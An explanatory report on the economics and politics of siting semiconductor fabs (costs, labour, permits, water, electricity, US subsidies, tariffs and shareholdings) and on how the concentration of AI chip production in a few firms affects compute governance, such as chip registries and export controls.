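# Where new semiconductor fabs get built and what that means for compute governance

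## Why does AI oversight depend on where chips are made?

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers. A modern one costs billions of dollars, and governments in the United States, Europe and Asia are paying chipmakers to build new ones on their soil. They do this mostly for jobs, for military reasons, or to protect their supply from a war or an earthquake. But the location of fabs also affects how easily anyone could oversee AI. Companies train and run large AI models on huge numbers of specialised processors, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced ones. Many proposals for monitoring or restraining AI depend on this concentration.

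### How an AI chip gets made

An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models, with its memory in the same package. This section uses Rubin, a recent design from the American company Nvidia, as an example. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia expected to begin production shipments of Rubin in the second half of fiscal 2027, roughly August 2026 to January 2027.

Work on an Nvidia chip starts in Santa Clara, California, where the company has its headquarters. Engineers decide what the chip should do and turn the design into files that describe every layer of the silicon. Nvidia owns no fab, so it sends the files to TSMC, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). The other big American designers of AI chips (AMD, Google and Amazon) also rely on TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). It estimates how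 much of the world's supply of each part the four designers use.

At the fab, TSMC builds the chip layer by layer. Technicians coat a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer onto it. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer and deposit new material. Repeating this cycle for every layer takes months. The finest patterns need an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical rectangular logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculation.

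A logic die on its own is not much use for AI, because it would spend most of its time waiting for data. It needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed right beside it to supply data quickly. Three other companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the 141 gigabytes on its older H200, and Epoch AI estimates that memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025.

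Advanced packaging then joins the logic die to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC also does most of this work for AI chips, using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It sets the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense, very short wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Packaging was the main limit on the supply of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory became the main limit later in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

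Engineers test dies while they are still on the wafer, since one bad die can spoil a package full of expensive memory, and then test the finished chip. Contractors such as King Yuan Electronics of Taiwan do much of this work.

The finished chip then goes into a computer. Nvidia mostly sells whole systems and modules, some of them through server makers such as Foxconn of Taiwan and Dell of the United States, which supply cloud companies and other data centre owners. One liquid-cooled rack from the generation before Rubin holds 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. Operators wire these racks together, and Nvidia says up to hundreds of thousands of chips can work as a single computer. The data centre can be almost anywhere with enough electricity, but a chip has very few possible routes before that last step.

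### Leading-edge and mature chips

Most chips have nothing to do with AI oversight. The industry sorts its technology into generations, called process nodes, and labels them in nanometres, such as 7nm, 5nm, 3nm and 2nm. The numbers no longer refer to the size of real features on the chip, as they once did, but a smaller number still means a newer and more capable process. Leading-edge chips come from the newest nodes. Rubin's logic die, for instance, uses TSMC's 3nm process.

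Mature chips come from older nodes, such as 28nm and above, and control car engines, washing machines and factory equipment. Many companies in many countries make them. They matter a great deal to the economy, as carmakers found when they ran short during the pandemic. But a fab equipped for 28nm cannot make 3nm logic chips, because it lacks the machines and its staff lack the experience. A country can therefore open several new fabs without changing who can make AI chips.

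Even a leading-edge fab may have little to do with AI. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment use the same wafers, and Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers of AI chips took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge supply in 2024 and 2025. After fabrication, the logic dies for AI chips still need HBM and packaging. When a government announces a new fab, it is useful to find out which node the fab will run and where its wafers will go next.

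### What compute governance is

"Compute" means computing power, and compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking, limiting or setting conditions on the chips it needs. The standard account is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. According to the paper, a government could use chips to learn who is building advanced AI, to steer computing power towards some projects and away from others, or to enforce rules that developers would otherwise ignore.

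Proposals for AI oversight vary widely in ambition. Under a modest version, companies would report their largest training runs. At the far end, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines how governments could use controls on specialised chips to maintain a worldwide halt on dangerous AI development, possibly for decades. Both versions require roughly the same information about where the chips are.

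AI depends on data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, but Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs.

Large AI clusters are detectable because they need so much power and space. A standard server with eight Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. That requires a big building, a power contract and a planning application. Clusters have grown a great deal since, which should make them harder to hide. However, an owner could still put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and most large data centres hold ordinary computers, so satellite photographs alone are not enough to identify an AI cluster.

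AI chips are *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if need be by unplugging it. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed, because anyone with the published method could copy it for free. By contrast, export controls (laws that require a government licence to send listed goods abroad) have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is used in AI chips. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024. New American controls then took effect, and Epoch AI describes the Chinese market as effectively closed from that point. Anthropic, an American AI developer with an obvious interest in limiting its Chinese competitors, has called the US controls on chips "incredibly successful". Other observers have long doubted how well the United States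 enforces them, but even imperfect controls are more feasible for chips than for a published algorithm.

Computing power is *quantifiable*. An official can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, but there is no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team. Analysts often convert mixed fleets of chips into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single H100. Rules can use such numbers. For example, an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025 required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵, so the threshold was about 100,000 H100s.

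The supply chain for compute is concentrated. In 2024, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, ASML was the only source of the EUV machines that TSMC depended on, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing such chips for data centres. Newcomers cannot easily break in, since EUV lithography alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

The last property, the industry's concentration, may be less permanent than the other three. A chip draws power, sits in one place and has a known speed wherever it is made, but Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the industry's concentration could change, which could make compute harder to govern. Concentration also supports the other properties. Officials can count the world's AI chips fairly easily because so few companies have the sales records, and they can cut off a buyer because the buyer has few other suppliers.

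Compute governance has weaknesses that would remain wherever fabs were built. The amount of computing power behind a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is, and some specialised systems could do harm with little of it. Better algorithms and chips steadily lower the cost of reaching any given level of ability, so a rule about large clusters covers fewer capable models over time unless someone updates it. Barnett and Scher say frontier training is highly visible today because it needs many thousands of advanced chips, and they warn that this could change. A register of who owns the world's computing power would also be a target for spies, and an oppressive government could abuse it. Controls also give the countries they target a reason to build their own supply chains, which would gradually reduce the concentration that made the controls work. The nineteen authors disagree about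 which of their proposals would be desirable.

### One rule, one supplier or many

Location would matter, for example, if a group of governments agreed that every new AI chip must get a unique identifier at the plant, and that the maker must enter it in a shared registry with the buyer's name. Sastry and colleagues discuss such a registry, in which sellers and resellers would also report each later transfer so that auditors could notice when a chip goes missing.

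If nearly all AI chips come from one company's plants, governments have only one company to persuade or compel, and buyers who object to a chip register have no other major supplier. Inspectors have to learn only one set of production records. They can compare the number of wafers that went in with the number of chips that came out, and ask about any discrepancy.

Now suppose that five companies in five countries make AI chips of similar quality. All five governments have to adopt matching versions of the rule and keep them in force after elections, and inspectors have to reconcile five sets of records. A buyer who wants to stay off the register needs only one supplier outside it, and that supplier's country gains sales by not adopting the rule. If that supplier makes a tenth of the world's AI chips, that tenth goes unregistered, and its buyers probably include the ones the other governments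 most wanted to know about.

Sastry and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could secretly build a fab to make untraced "ghost chips" near the best quality, because the work is so difficult. That seems right. In the five-country case, the harder problem is a publicly known fab operating legally in a country that never joined.

One company can own fabs in several countries. It then has one management and one set of records but answers to more than one government, so adding countries affects oversight differently from adding companies. Governments could also require the identifier to be added during packaging, when the logic die and memory are joined, instead of at the fab. The number of packaging plants would then matter more than the number of fabs, so the spread of each production step matters separately.

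This became a practical matter in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined legislation to pace AI development and repeated his call for coordination with China while the United States keeps its export controls (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Countries that agree to slow down will want to check on one another, so the Institute for Progress, a think tank, responded to the letter by urging Washington to keep track of where American chips are sold and to develop ways of monitoring other countries' computing power.

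## What decides where a fab is built?

A fab runs for decades, so the sites that chipmakers choose now will affect who can make AI chips well into the 2040s. BCG, a consultancy, estimated in 2023 that a fab for 2nm chips opening in 2026 would cost $35 billion to $43 billion to build and run for ten years. When choosing a site, a company considers costs, workers, building time, suppliers, water, electricity and the chance of losing the plant to an earthquake or a war, as well as the money governments offer to influence its decision.

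### Cost

Chips cost more to make in the United States than in Taiwan, but estimates of the difference run from under 10% to over 100%, and they mostly measure different things. News reports often say that an American fab costs at least 50% more to build and run, and some, such as The Hilltop's *Taiwan Strait Tensions Push Countries to Diversify Semiconductor Supply Chains*, give no source. *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025), by TechInsights chip analyst Dan Hutcheson, put the difference at less than 10%. After a reader pointed out that TechInsights' own cost model showed American wafers costing more than twice as much, Hutcheson explained the discrepancy in *US/Taiwan cost differences, Trump's Tariff Day impact*. The McKinsey Global Institute has examined construction costs separately.

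| Source | US cost compared with Taiwan | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | Under 10% more | One wafer, from two identical fabs built at the same time |
| TechInsights, quoting a rule of thumb | About 50% more | The first fab on a new site, with an untrained workforce |
| Hutcheson | More than double | One wafer, from a new US fab and from an older Taiwanese one |
| McKinsey Global Institute | At least double | Construction only, without the equipment |

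The lowest figure is low because equipment accounts for well over two-thirds of a wafer's cost, and ASML and the other toolmakers charge roughly the same price everywhere. Labour accounts for less than 2% because modern fabs are highly automated, so even if American labour cost three times as much, the wafer would cost only about 4% more.

The figure of more than double compares a new American fab with TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan. Accountants spread the price of a machine over several years (depreciation), and Fab 18 has already written off much of its equipment, so its wafers look very cheap in the accounts. The comparison is a poor guide to where a company should build its next 2nm fab, because the company would have to buy new machines in either country. It is more useful for mature chips, where a new plant has to compete on price with old plants that are already paid for.

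TechInsights' comparison assumes that the two fabs run equally well, but a new site usually runs less well at first. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported that depreciation per wafer is about four times higher in the United States, partly because an American fab spreads its costs over far fewer wafers. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company's finance chief said that overseas fabs would lower its gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs) by 2 to 3 percentage points in the early years and 3 to 4 points later.

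That figure is an average over the whole company, so it understates the gap between the overseas fabs and Taiwan's. If the overseas fabs bring in 20% of TSMC's sales, a loss of 3 to 4 points overall means their margins are 15 to 20 points lower than Taiwan's. If a Taiwanese wafer costs $30 to make and sells for $100, an overseas wafer at the same price would cost $45 to $50, or 50% to 67% more. This estimate is rough, and it mixes Arizona with less advanced fabs in Japan and Germany. Still, it suggests that the 50% claim may be reasonable for a site's early years even if 10% is right for two well-established fabs.

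TSMC can afford the higher cost of making chips in the United States. Its gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so it sells its products for about three times what they cost to make. Customers also pay part of the extra cost. Asia Business Daily's *Arizona Wafer Plant Unveils First Chips* reported in July 2025 that TSMC's American-made chips cost up to 20% more, and that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, intended to keep buying them.

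Makers of mature chips have less room to absorb higher costs. The McKinsey Global Institute modelled a fab that makes 400,000 wafers a year at 28nm. Labour was under 10% of the cost in Taiwan, but it accounted for about half of the cost gap between Taiwan and the United States and more than a third of the gap with Germany. (Labour matters much more here than TechInsights found, probably in part because 28nm equipment is cheaper.) Construction accounted for another 30% to 40%. A wafer from the German fab cost about $4,000 over the plant's lifetime. Public aid worth roughly half of the investment, about the share Germany gave a TSMC joint venture in Dresden, lowered that to about $3,000, close to Taiwan's cost. Chips of this kind reportedly sell for 25% to 30% less in China than elsewhere.

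### A worked example

A hypothetical fab costs $20 billion in the United States, with $15 billion for equipment and $5 billion for the building. In Taiwan, it would need the same equipment, but the building would cost half as much. The American tax credit for chip factories has been 35% since July 2025, according to *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026). Taiwan's 2023 law offered 5%, on equipment only. The example assumes that Washington also gives a $2 billion grant, that all of the American spending qualifies for the credit, and that the grant does not reduce the credit.

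| | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Building | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Tax credit | −$7 billion | −$0.75 billion |
| Grant | −$2 billion | none |
| **Cost to the company** | **$11 billion** | **$16.75 billion** |

Subsidies take the American fab from costing $2.5 billion more to costing almost $6 billion less, and the company can put the savings towards higher running costs. Most of the change comes from the tax credit, although grants get most of the publicity. Real projects benefit less than this because some spending does not qualify and the company has to raise the money long before the government pays its share.

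Delay can also cancel the benefit. If investors expect a return of 10% a year, a finished $20 billion fab that stands idle for a year costs them $2 billion, as much as the whole grant. A shortage of electricians can therefore matter more than their wages, because it can delay the fab's opening.

### Workers

A shortage of skilled workers can delay a new fab, as TSMC found in Arizona. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, told analysts that there was "an insufficient amount of skilled workers" to build the fab, and the company put off the start of production from 2024 to 2025. According to Fortune (2023), it was also trying to get faster visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers.

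The local building unions objected angrily. Aaron Butler, who led a council representing more than 15,000 construction workers, replied that Arizonans had been building fabs for Intel for 40 years and that the unions had supplied all the labour TSMC requested. He accused the company of using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign workers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers*. South China Morning Post's *US trade union fights TSMC plan to use Taiwanese workers* reported that a union petition asked politicians to block the visas. TSMC told Manufacturing Dive that the foreign workers would come temporarily, had experience with the particular tools, and would train local people.

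Manufacturing Dive reported that the two sides reached an agreement in December 2023, but it didn't end the shortage. A month later, TSMC delayed its second Arizona fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. Construction Dive reported that Liu blamed a lack of skilled workers and problems securing federal money.

Both sides had a point. Arizona did have experienced fab builders, but Intel and TSMC were building at the same time, and Karsten and Koslosky report a shortage of electricians and pipefitters who had worked on cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where fabs process wafers. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) explains that TSMC also directs construction itself and contracts out each job separately, instead of hiring one contractor to run everything. The company brought three of its usual contractors from Taiwan. According to TechSpot, it also brought in about half of its construction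 workers from Texas and paid for their relocation and housing.

The first fab started high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024, earlier than the revised date. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles as fabs and packaging ramp* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab was contributing to profits by July 2026. The head of TSMC Arizona said its yield, the share of working chips, was about four percentage points higher than at similar fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that this comparison somewhat overstates Arizona's performance, since TSMC had already spent two years perfecting the process in Taiwan and the early Arizona chips were small. A speck of dust is less likely to land on a small chip than on a big AI processor.

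Running a fab takes a different group of people. Technicians, who maintain the machines, usually come from the area, and colleges can train them fairly quickly. Engineers are harder to find. Those without industry experience need another one to two years of training, and American chip companies rely heavily on foreigners. By a 2022 estimate, 22% of the industry's engineers and software developers were not US citizens. At a workshop that Karsten and Koslosky's research centre held in 2025, industry representatives worried less about technicians than about immigration rules for people with advanced degrees.

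Forecasts of the American chip worker shortage vary a lot. An analysis from before the 2022 CHIPS Act, which funds American chip factories, predicted a shortage of 67,000 people in manufacturing and design, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). McKinsey and the foundation of SEMI, an industry association, more recently forecast a shortage of 127,000 to 157,000 by 2030. The lower figure assumes that companies will need about 189,000 more workers and can expect to find about 62,000, according to *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*, published by In Business Phoenix.

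These numbers warrant a little scepticism because they depend on companies building what they have announced on time, and because the SEMI Foundation runs training programmes that a large shortage would help to justify. More than 900 people completed a ten-day technician course set up in Arizona with Intel and TSMC, yet many of those surveyed afterwards were still looking for work because employers had slowed their hiring. A region can be short of process engineers and still have more new technicians than jobs for them.

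### Permits and building time

Building a fab takes 38 months in the United States, 34 in Europe, 23 in Singapore and Malaysia, and 19 in Taiwan, according to Exyte, an engineering company that builds them (Tom's Hardware, *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*). These totals assume the fastest likely permits, so a slow application would add several months.

Building a fab takes 19 months longer in the United States than in Taiwan. Permits and design account for 8 of those months, and construction for 11. Taiwanese crews work around the clock, which American crews generally don't do. The McKinsey Global Institute also thinks permits matter less than construction, because a company can apply for some of them while it is building. But it adds that strict regulations can force a company to use a design that takes longer to build, so the two causes are hard to separate.

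TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has put more of the blame on bureaucracy. He said that Arizona took at least twice as long as Taiwan and that every step needed a permit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bureaucracy and distance mean TSMC's U.S. fabs may always be behind Taiwan*. This was partly because local government had no rules for building such a plant, so TSMC paid experts to help write them. "We ended up establishing 18,000 rules, which cost us $35 million," Wei said, in a report by Wen-Yee Lee of Reuters. The delay matters more than the expense, which is small for a project of this size. Taiwan sets a maximum time for some approvals.

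Much of this penalty falls on the first fab at a site. TSMC has cut its American building time from about three years to between one and a half and two, according to Taiwanese press reports cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026). BCG estimates that expanding or refitting an existing plant saves one to two years over building on empty land, which helps explain why chipmakers keep adding to the same few places. TSMC broke ground on the fifth phase of its Arizona site on December 4, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026).

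### Suppliers

A fab needs a constant supply of gases, chemicals and spare parts, and a stopped machine is very expensive. One of TSMC's senior executives credits the company's success to a "one-hour semiconductor ecosystem", meaning its fabs in Taiwan can get anything they need within an hour. Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC is headquartered, hosts at least 189 chip-related companies, and all of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan are within a three-hour drive of each other.

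Most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had not opened plants in Arizona by late 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. Wei has said that chemicals cost five times as much in the United States, so TSMC shipped sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucked it to Arizona. Relying on new suppliers also brings risks. TSMC runs its own gas plants in Taiwan, but in Arizona it hired the gas company Linde. An outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab, and TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's profit fell from about $140 million in one quarter to $1.4 million in the next.

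TSMC's new fabs also depend on its research centre in Hsinchu. The engineers who develop a new process there also have to fix it when it goes wrong, so TSMC starts each process at a fab nearby and moves it abroad later. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, concluded that "Taiwan will always be first." TSMC makes 4nm chips in Arizona now and expects to begin 3nm production there in 2027, but it already sells 2nm chips made in Taiwan.

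### Water

Fabs wash each wafer many times, because a trace of salt or dust can ruin a circuit. Tap water is too dirty for this, so the fab turns it into ultrapure water. The fab filters the water, forces it through membranes that hold back dissolved salts (reverse osmosis), removes the remaining charged particles with resins, and uses ultraviolet light to destroy bacteria and organic matter.

A fab can collect used rinse water in separate drains. Lightly contaminated water can go back to the start of the process or into the cooling towers. Water that contains strong acids or metals needs more treatment, and the last few percent are the most expensive to recover.

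TSMC's first Arizona fab needs about 4.7 million gallons (18 million litres) of water a day, in a desert state that has already lost part of its share of the Colorado River. The fab was designed to reuse about 65% of its water, and TSMC is building an on-site treatment plant to raise that to around 90%. The fab would then draw roughly half a million gallons a day, not counting evaporation.

A wet climate doesn't guarantee a fab enough water either. No typhoon hit Taiwan in 2020, and by the spring of 2021 the island had its worst drought in more than half a century. The government stopped irrigating over 70,000 hectares of farmland and told large factories in some areas to cut their water use by up to 15%. TSMC hired tanker trucks to bring in water and kept its fabs running. The farmers lost their crop and received compensation. When water runs short, a government is likely to protect its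 most valuable industry, so drought may be more of a political problem for chipmakers than a technical one.

### Electricity

Leading-edge fabs use a lot of power, partly because EUV machines are inefficient. TSMC alone used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2023, and Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel.

Energy prices are a fairly minor factor. Industrial energy costs about 30% more in Germany than in Taiwan, and about 40% less in the United States, according to the McKinsey Global Institute. But utilities explain only about a tenth of the cost gap between Germany and Taiwan, and cheap power offsets only a small part of America's higher costs.

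Getting enough power to one place is the more serious problem. South Korea is building a group of fabs for Samsung and SK Hynix at Yongin, south of Seoul. When complete, it will need about 15 gigawatts, roughly the output of 15 large nuclear reactors. Gas plants on the site could supply only part of that, and people who live along the routes of the new power lines have protested. In late 2025 the country's energy minister publicly questioned whether all of the fabs should go there instead of in the south. The south has more electricity to spare, but most of the engineers want to live near Seoul.

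Micron's planned memory site near Syracuse, New York, is easier to supply with power at first because it is next to a large existing substation. Its four fabs would eventually use about 16 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as New Hampshire and Vermont combined.

The power supply also has to be reliable. In February 2021 a winter storm led to power cuts across Texas and shut down Samsung's fab in Austin. The fab took more than a month to recover fully, and Samsung lost at least 300 billion won (about $270 million). Later that year Samsung chose Taylor, a town less than an hour's drive from Austin, for a new $17 billion fab.

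### Earthquakes, theft and war

Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, so chipmakers there mount sensitive machines on special supports and stop them automatically when the ground shakes. BCG lists these measures among the local requirements that make a fab more expensive. An earthquake near Tainan in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) after insurance, less than 1% of its revenue for the quarter. A much stronger earthquake directly under the main fabs could cost far more, and that risk is hard to spread because so many fabs are on one island.

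Companies also worry that a foreign site will leak their secrets, but keeping production at home is only a partial defence. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees with stealing the company's 2nm process secrets in Taiwan. One of the three had gone to work for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker.

Concern about technology leaks may have helped stop a fab in the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that TSMC was discussing one with American officials. The talks reportedly collapsed because Washington wanted sovereign control over the site, which the Emirates would not accept, and because of fears that technology would reach China. TSMC said the next month that it had no plans for a fab in the Middle East. Staffing was also an obstacle, according to Patel and colleagues, because TSMC has a limited number of Taiwanese engineers who can start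 up a foreign fab and it needed them in Arizona.

The possibility of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, or a blockade, affects where customers want their chips made. According to reports that TrendForce summarised, Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm are taking this risk into account, and customers had already reserved the output of TSMC's first four Arizona fabs by March 2026. Commercial property insurance usually excludes war, so chipmakers can't rely on it to cover the risk. The economist Mary Lovely told The Hilltop that production would shift through new capacity, "not movement of existing operations away from Taiwan".

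Defence ministries also worry that someone could tamper with foreign chips, so they want domestic ones. But they buy too few to fill a modern fab. The Pentagon accounts for only 1% or 2% of chip demand, so the US government pays extra for the chips it wants. In 2024 it awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make chips for the military in secure facilities.

### What rules a site out

Most of these factors make a site more expensive but don't rule it out. TSMC now plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona despite high wages, expensive chemicals, slow permits and very little water. Earthquakes have not driven chipmakers out of Taiwan or Japan. A company can work around all of these problems if a government pays enough or if customers are frightened enough of a war.

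Electricity can rule out a site, at least for some years, because a fab cannot open until the power lines and generators it needs are in place. Water could also rule out a site that has no large source and no treatment plant. A rich country can solve both problems with enough time, usually by choosing another town within its borders.

A government can also veto a fab, as the Emirati case suggests, and a veto can exclude a whole country however much money it offers. The United States has a say in where TSMC builds because TSMC depends on American technology and customers, and Taiwan does because TSMC is Taiwanese.

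Of the things a new fab needs, a company that already knows how to make leading-edge chips is the hardest to buy. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that governments' money was "nice to have" but that there was no shortcut, because a customer needs about five years to choose a process, test it and bring it into mass production with a foundry. He has an interest in discouraging rivals, but TSMC's early troubles in Arizona support him, since it already had the process, the customers and the money. Governments have therefore had more success attracting new fabs from the few companies that can already make such chips than creating new companies. This means that more governments have a leading-edge fab on their soil, but those overseeing AI have few new firms to monitor.

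## What are subsidies and tariffs building in the United States?

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but American fabs make few of them. The United States uses roughly a quarter of the world's semiconductors and fully manufactures only about 10% of the ones it needs, according to the presidential proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, January 2026). Since 2022, two administrations have tried to raise that share, first by paying chipmakers to build in the country and later by threatening to tax those that don't.

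### Grants and loans

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. It gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to spend on chip plants, mostly as grants, and also let it offer loans. The department negotiated with each applicant separately, and most of the large agreements became final in November and December 2024.

| Company | Grant agreed in 2024 | Investment it supported | Grant as a share |
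|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | about $90 billion | 9% |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | $65 billion | 10% |
| Micron | $6.2 billion | about $125 billion | 5% |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | $37 billion | 13% |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.5 billion | about $13 billion | 12% |
| SK Hynix | $0.46 billion | $3.9 billion | 12% |
| Amkor | $0.41 billion | $2 billion | 20% |

A grant of about 10% roughly covers the extra cost of constructing the building in the United States instead of Taiwan. It helps a company much less if it has no customers for the new fab. The department pays in instalments as the company reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing a building or starting production, so the company must spend several dollars of its own to collect each dollar of grant. Recipients also accept limits on expanding in China.

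### The tax credit

The same law created a 25% tax credit for chip factories, which Congress raised in July 2025 to 35% for plants that enter service from 2026 onwards. Companies don't have to apply or negotiate for the credit, the total has no cap, and a company that owes too little tax to use it can take it as cash. Companies can therefore count on the credit when they compare sites, which they couldn't do with a grant still under discussion.

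The credit is also worth more than the grants. If all of Samsung's $37 billion investment qualified at 35%, the company would get about $13 billion, nearly three times its grant.

The 2025 law kept the original deadline, which requires construction to begin before the end of 2026. This gives companies a reason to break ground early, even on fabs they won't need for years. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona phase on December 4, less than four weeks before the deadline, though it may have had other reasons for choosing that date.

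### Government shareholdings

By the summer of 2025 Intel had collected only $2.2 billion of its grant, and its largest new site, in Ohio, was years behind schedule. In August the Trump administration converted the remaining $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion from a programme for military chips, into a 9.9% stake in Intel at $20.47 a share.

The agreement was a worse deal for Intel's shareholders than a grant, because they gave up part of the company for money it had already been promised. But Intel badly needed the cash, and got it without having to reach the remaining milestones. The agreement also lets the government buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel stops owning a majority of its manufacturing business. That makes it more expensive for Intel to sell its fabs, and Intel is the only American company that develops its own leading-edge processes for logic chips.

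In October 2026 President Trump said the government would also receive shares in GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that makes mature chips, according to ABC News' *GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in NY* (2026). These shareholdings give the government a conflict of interest, because it sets tariffs and export rules for the whole industry while owning part of two companies in it.

### Tariffs

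Section 232 of a 1962 trade law allows the president to tax imports that threaten national security. Trump used it in January 2026 to put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including many AI chips, and on some products containing them.

The tariff exempts chips for US data centres, research, startups, repairs, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, which covers most American buyers. It mainly applies to chips that pass through the United States on their way to customers abroad, such as the H200s that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Importers can often reclaim a tariff when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation in the Federal Register rules that out here.

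So far, the tariff has cost the AI industry little. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that importers brought $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the country in the first half of 2026 and paid little or none of the tariff on them. If the full 25% had applied to all of them, importers would have owed about $36 billion.

Chipmakers worry more about what may come next. The January proclamation describes a second phase with broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, and lower rates for companies that invest in American production. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summarised the idea as "if you build here, you don't pay" (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). Officials were also considering tariffs on laptops, games consoles and servers that contain foreign chips.

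The Commerce Department was due to give the president a review of the data centre market by July 1, and he could end that exemption in response. The review was still unpublished in late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association estimated in a study that ending the exemption would cost $90 billion a year and result in 243,000 fewer jobs. The association represents large technology companies that buy these chips, so its estimate is probably too high. But a tariff on servers would make it more expensive to build data centres in the United States, and some companies would build them elsewhere.

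A chipmaker deciding where to build in 2026 can't know what the tariff will be when the fab opens in 2030, so an American fab works as insurance. If the broad tariff takes effect, the company will have a plant that avoids it and perhaps a discount on its other imports. Otherwise, it will have paid somewhat more for a fab that it can still use.

### Money from Taiwan and Japan

In a January 2026 trade deal, Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in the American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026).

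The Commerce Department's published terms allow a Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States to import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying Section 232 tariffs. The allowance falls to 1.5 times capacity once the fab is finished. A company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. To keep the larger allowance, it has to start another fab. This incentive is worth little while most imports are exempt from the tariffs.

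In 2025 Japan agreed to finance $550 billion of projects in the United States in return for lower tariffs on Japanese goods. The American president chooses the projects. GlobalFoundries is to receive up to $21 billion of this money for two fabs in Malta, New York. About $10 billion will speed up a fab due to open in 2029, and most of the rest will pay for a second one. A GlobalFoundries spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company's earlier federal funding would go to other semiconductor projects.

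The Japanese money changes GlobalFoundries' decision far more than its 2024 grant did. The grant covered about an eighth of the cost of its plans, while the Japanese money appears to cover most of the cost of two fabs.

### The sites at the end of 2026

| Site | What it makes or will make | Status | Start of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4nm logic | Running | Late 2024 |
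| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | 1.8nm logic | Running | 2025 |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | 2nm logic | Trial runs | Early 2027 at full scale |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3nm logic | Building finished | Second half of 2027 |
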